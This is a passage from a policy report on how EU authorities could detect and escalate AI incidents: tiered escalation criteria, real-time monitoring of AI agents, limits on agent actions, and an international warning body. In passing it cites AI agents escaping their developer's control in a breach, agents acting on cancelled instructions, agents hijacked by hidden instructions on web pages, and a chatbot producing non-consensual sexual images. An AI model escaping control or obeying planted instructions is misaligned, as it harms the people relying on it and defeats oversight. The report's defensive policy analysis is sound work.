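A faster reporting channel helps little if nobody has to report until people have been hurt. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria that would lead to some earlier reports. They started with 27 possible factors from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and could be assessed with the information officials are likely to have.

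An official would work through the criteria in order:

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate danger | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
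| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents have the same root cause? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least Level 4 ("severe") out of 5? | Needed for escalation under criterion 6 |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | With Level 4 harm or above, escalate |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Strengthens the case for escalation |
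| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? | If so, send an alert |

The third criterion would make the biggest difference in the Union. It follows the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak. The Hugging Face breach should have met this criterion as soon as OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped, so nobody would have had to decide first whether the damage counted as serious harm. The Code of Practice already commits signatories to report leaked weights, but it gives them five days to do so.

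The criteria would be less useful when a company discovers a dangerous ability in its own tests. The third criterion is meant for events in actual use, so the model that could work out how to disable substations might not trigger it.

#### How the criteria performed

For each of their ten cases, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed.

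The criteria worked best for a single, clearly harmful event. A Chinese-linked group's use of Claude to spy on critical infrastructure led to immediate escalation. The researchers seem to have read the third criterion broadly, since espionage by people using a model does not obviously match any of its three dangers.

Harm spread over many people was harder to rate. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither case reached Level 4 on the numerical scale in any single category of harm, but the researchers escalated both because they judged the combined harm to be severe. Two of the five escalations therefore depended partly on judgement.

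The three discarded cases included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it was reasonable under the first criterion, but officials could also discard an urgent case because they did not yet know the cause. In the first hours of the ambulance case, for example, they would know only that ambulances were late.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would raise false alarms or miss real emergencies. The researchers also chose and classified the cases themselves, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

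#### Watching for unusual changes

The researchers suggest setting a normal range for constant, low-level harm and raising an alarm when the figures leave that range. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. Suppose call-ranking software normally marks 2% of stroke calls as routine. If the figure jumped to 10% after an update, the control room could alert the provider and the authorities before anyone had proved that the change caused a patient's death.

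Somebody would first have to collect reliable figures, and companies would have to measure harm the same way. AI companies have much of the data on chatbots but the least reason to report bad news, which the researchers see as an argument for compulsory reporting.

No government appears to have adopted the eight criteria. The Union could use some of them without changing the AI Act. For example, the cyber networks could include loss of control over an AI agent in the severity scale they must agree on by June 2027. Requiring reports before harm occurs would mean amending the Act.

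### Monitoring AI agents while they work

The organisations that use AI agents could often detect problems before the companies that make them do. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that EU rules focus too much on testing products before sale and too little on what agents do afterwards. An agent that behaves safely in a test can behave differently a month later because it has new tools or has read a web page with hidden malicious instructions.

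They recommend that organisations monitor agents in real time, keep records of their actions and limit what they can do. Organisations should also be able to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. For agents in critical sectors, they want minimum security requirements and rules on what public buyers must demand from suppliers. They also want a way to cut attackers off from the cloud computing, hosting and payment services that hostile agents need.

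Their most direct proposal for crisis response is to create shared channels for reporting unusual agent behaviour. ENISA would lead this work with national CSIRTs and the centres through which companies in a sector share threat information. Agreed categories of failure would make the reports easier to compare. This could have helped in the four-country example, where the distributors and hospitals might both have reported agents acting on cancelled instructions, even though the damage looked unrelated.

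The strongest objection is that people may be too slow to intervene. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is not ready for agents*, it may be technically impossible to stop or reverse the actions of agents operating at superhuman speed. For example, an engineer who sees an alarm cannot undo a command that has already destroyed a transformer. Csernatoni and Pawlak accept that some countermeasures may have to be automated, which raises the problem of controlling the AI that defends a network.

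The objection is much weaker against limits set in advance. A distributor could program its switches to reject any command to reconnect a line under repair unless an engineer confirms it. This limit would work however fast the agent acted, even if nobody was watching. It would also cost much less than staffing a control room around the clock to monitor agents. That matters for small hospitals and local authorities, which Csernatoni and Pawlak expect to be among the most vulnerable.

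Some operators could introduce such limits within weeks. An EU-wide requirement would take much longer, because the AI Act does not regulate agents as a separate category and legislators would have to decide which agents and sectors to cover. ENISA could publish guidance in the meantime.

### An international body

European monitoring cannot detect a failure that has so far occurred only in Canada or the United States. If the faulty model update had reached Canadian hospitals a day before European ones, an international warning on Monday could have led the Danish and Italian hospitals to check their agents before Tuesday.

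Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for closer cooperation, on 21 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories want governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could bring governments together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold. That would be useful for a model like Mythos, but ordinary hospital agents might not cross any such threshold, even if a fault in them caused an emergency.

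Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the civil society letter urges EU leaders to support. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed an AI safety organisation with other governments by September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, he said a global board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

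The most useful feature of any such body for European crisis managers would be a contact point in each country that is staffed at night and allowed to share what a company has reported. The body would not need the power to regulate companies. Governments might agree on such contact points more easily than on common safety standards.

The main obstacle is that neither the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, nor China signed the September appeal. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that the US was rejecting any push to regulate the technology. EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make an agreement more likely, but von der Leyen expects one to take time. Without the US, an international body could still pass on warnings from Canadian or Japanese hospitals, but it would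 be less likely to learn early what had gone wrong inside an American company.

Companies can share warnings without waiting for a treaty. According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), some of the largest AI companies joined governments and researchers in Paris on 9 November in pledging to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge could bring information to Europe sooner than a new institution would, if the companies know whom to contact and are willing to report incidents before they can fully explain them.

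### Comparing the proposals

The times in this table are estimates, except where the Commission has set a date.

| Proposal | Soonest effect | Legal change needed | Gap it would help close |
|---|---|---|---|
| European evaluation capacity | 2027 | None, but it needs funding | Europe relies on foreign evaluators to find dangerous abilities |
| Access Blueprint with contingency measures | End of 2026, if on time | None | The Union has no plan for suddenly losing a model used in cybersecurity |
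| Single entry point without the AI Act | Late 2028 | New EU law | Companies report the same incident several times |
| Single entry point with the AI Act | Late 2028 | New EU law that also covers AI Act reports | AI and cyber authorities receive separate reports |
| Escalation criteria | Months as guidance, years as a duty | None for guidance; an amendment to the AI Act for a duty | Reports start only after harm, and small incidents stay separate |
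| Monitoring and limits for agents | Weeks for one operator, years across the Union | None for voluntary use; new rules for a duty | Operators notice failures late or cannot stop them |
| International body | Years | International agreement | Europe learns late about failures elsewhere |
| Paris pledge to share warnings | Now | None | Companies may not warn authorities outside their own country |

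In an emergency in early 2027, limits on AI agents would probably do the most good, because they could prevent some of the damage and an operator can introduce them without waiting for a regulator. They would do little about wrong medical advice from a chatbot, because that harm comes from people acting on the advice.

The easiest way to connect the AI Office and the cyber networks would be to set shared escalation criteria. Officials could agree on a short list of events that the AI Office would report to EU-CyCLONe within hours, such as an escaped AI agent or the same model failing in two countries. The list would be voluntary, so it would work only if officials on both sides practised using it.

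The single entry point would take longer but could make the exchange of reports routine. To achieve that, legislators would have to add the AI Act to it and let CSIRTs see the relevant AI reports. Doing both in the current negotiations would be simpler than reopening the law after ENISA had built the platform.
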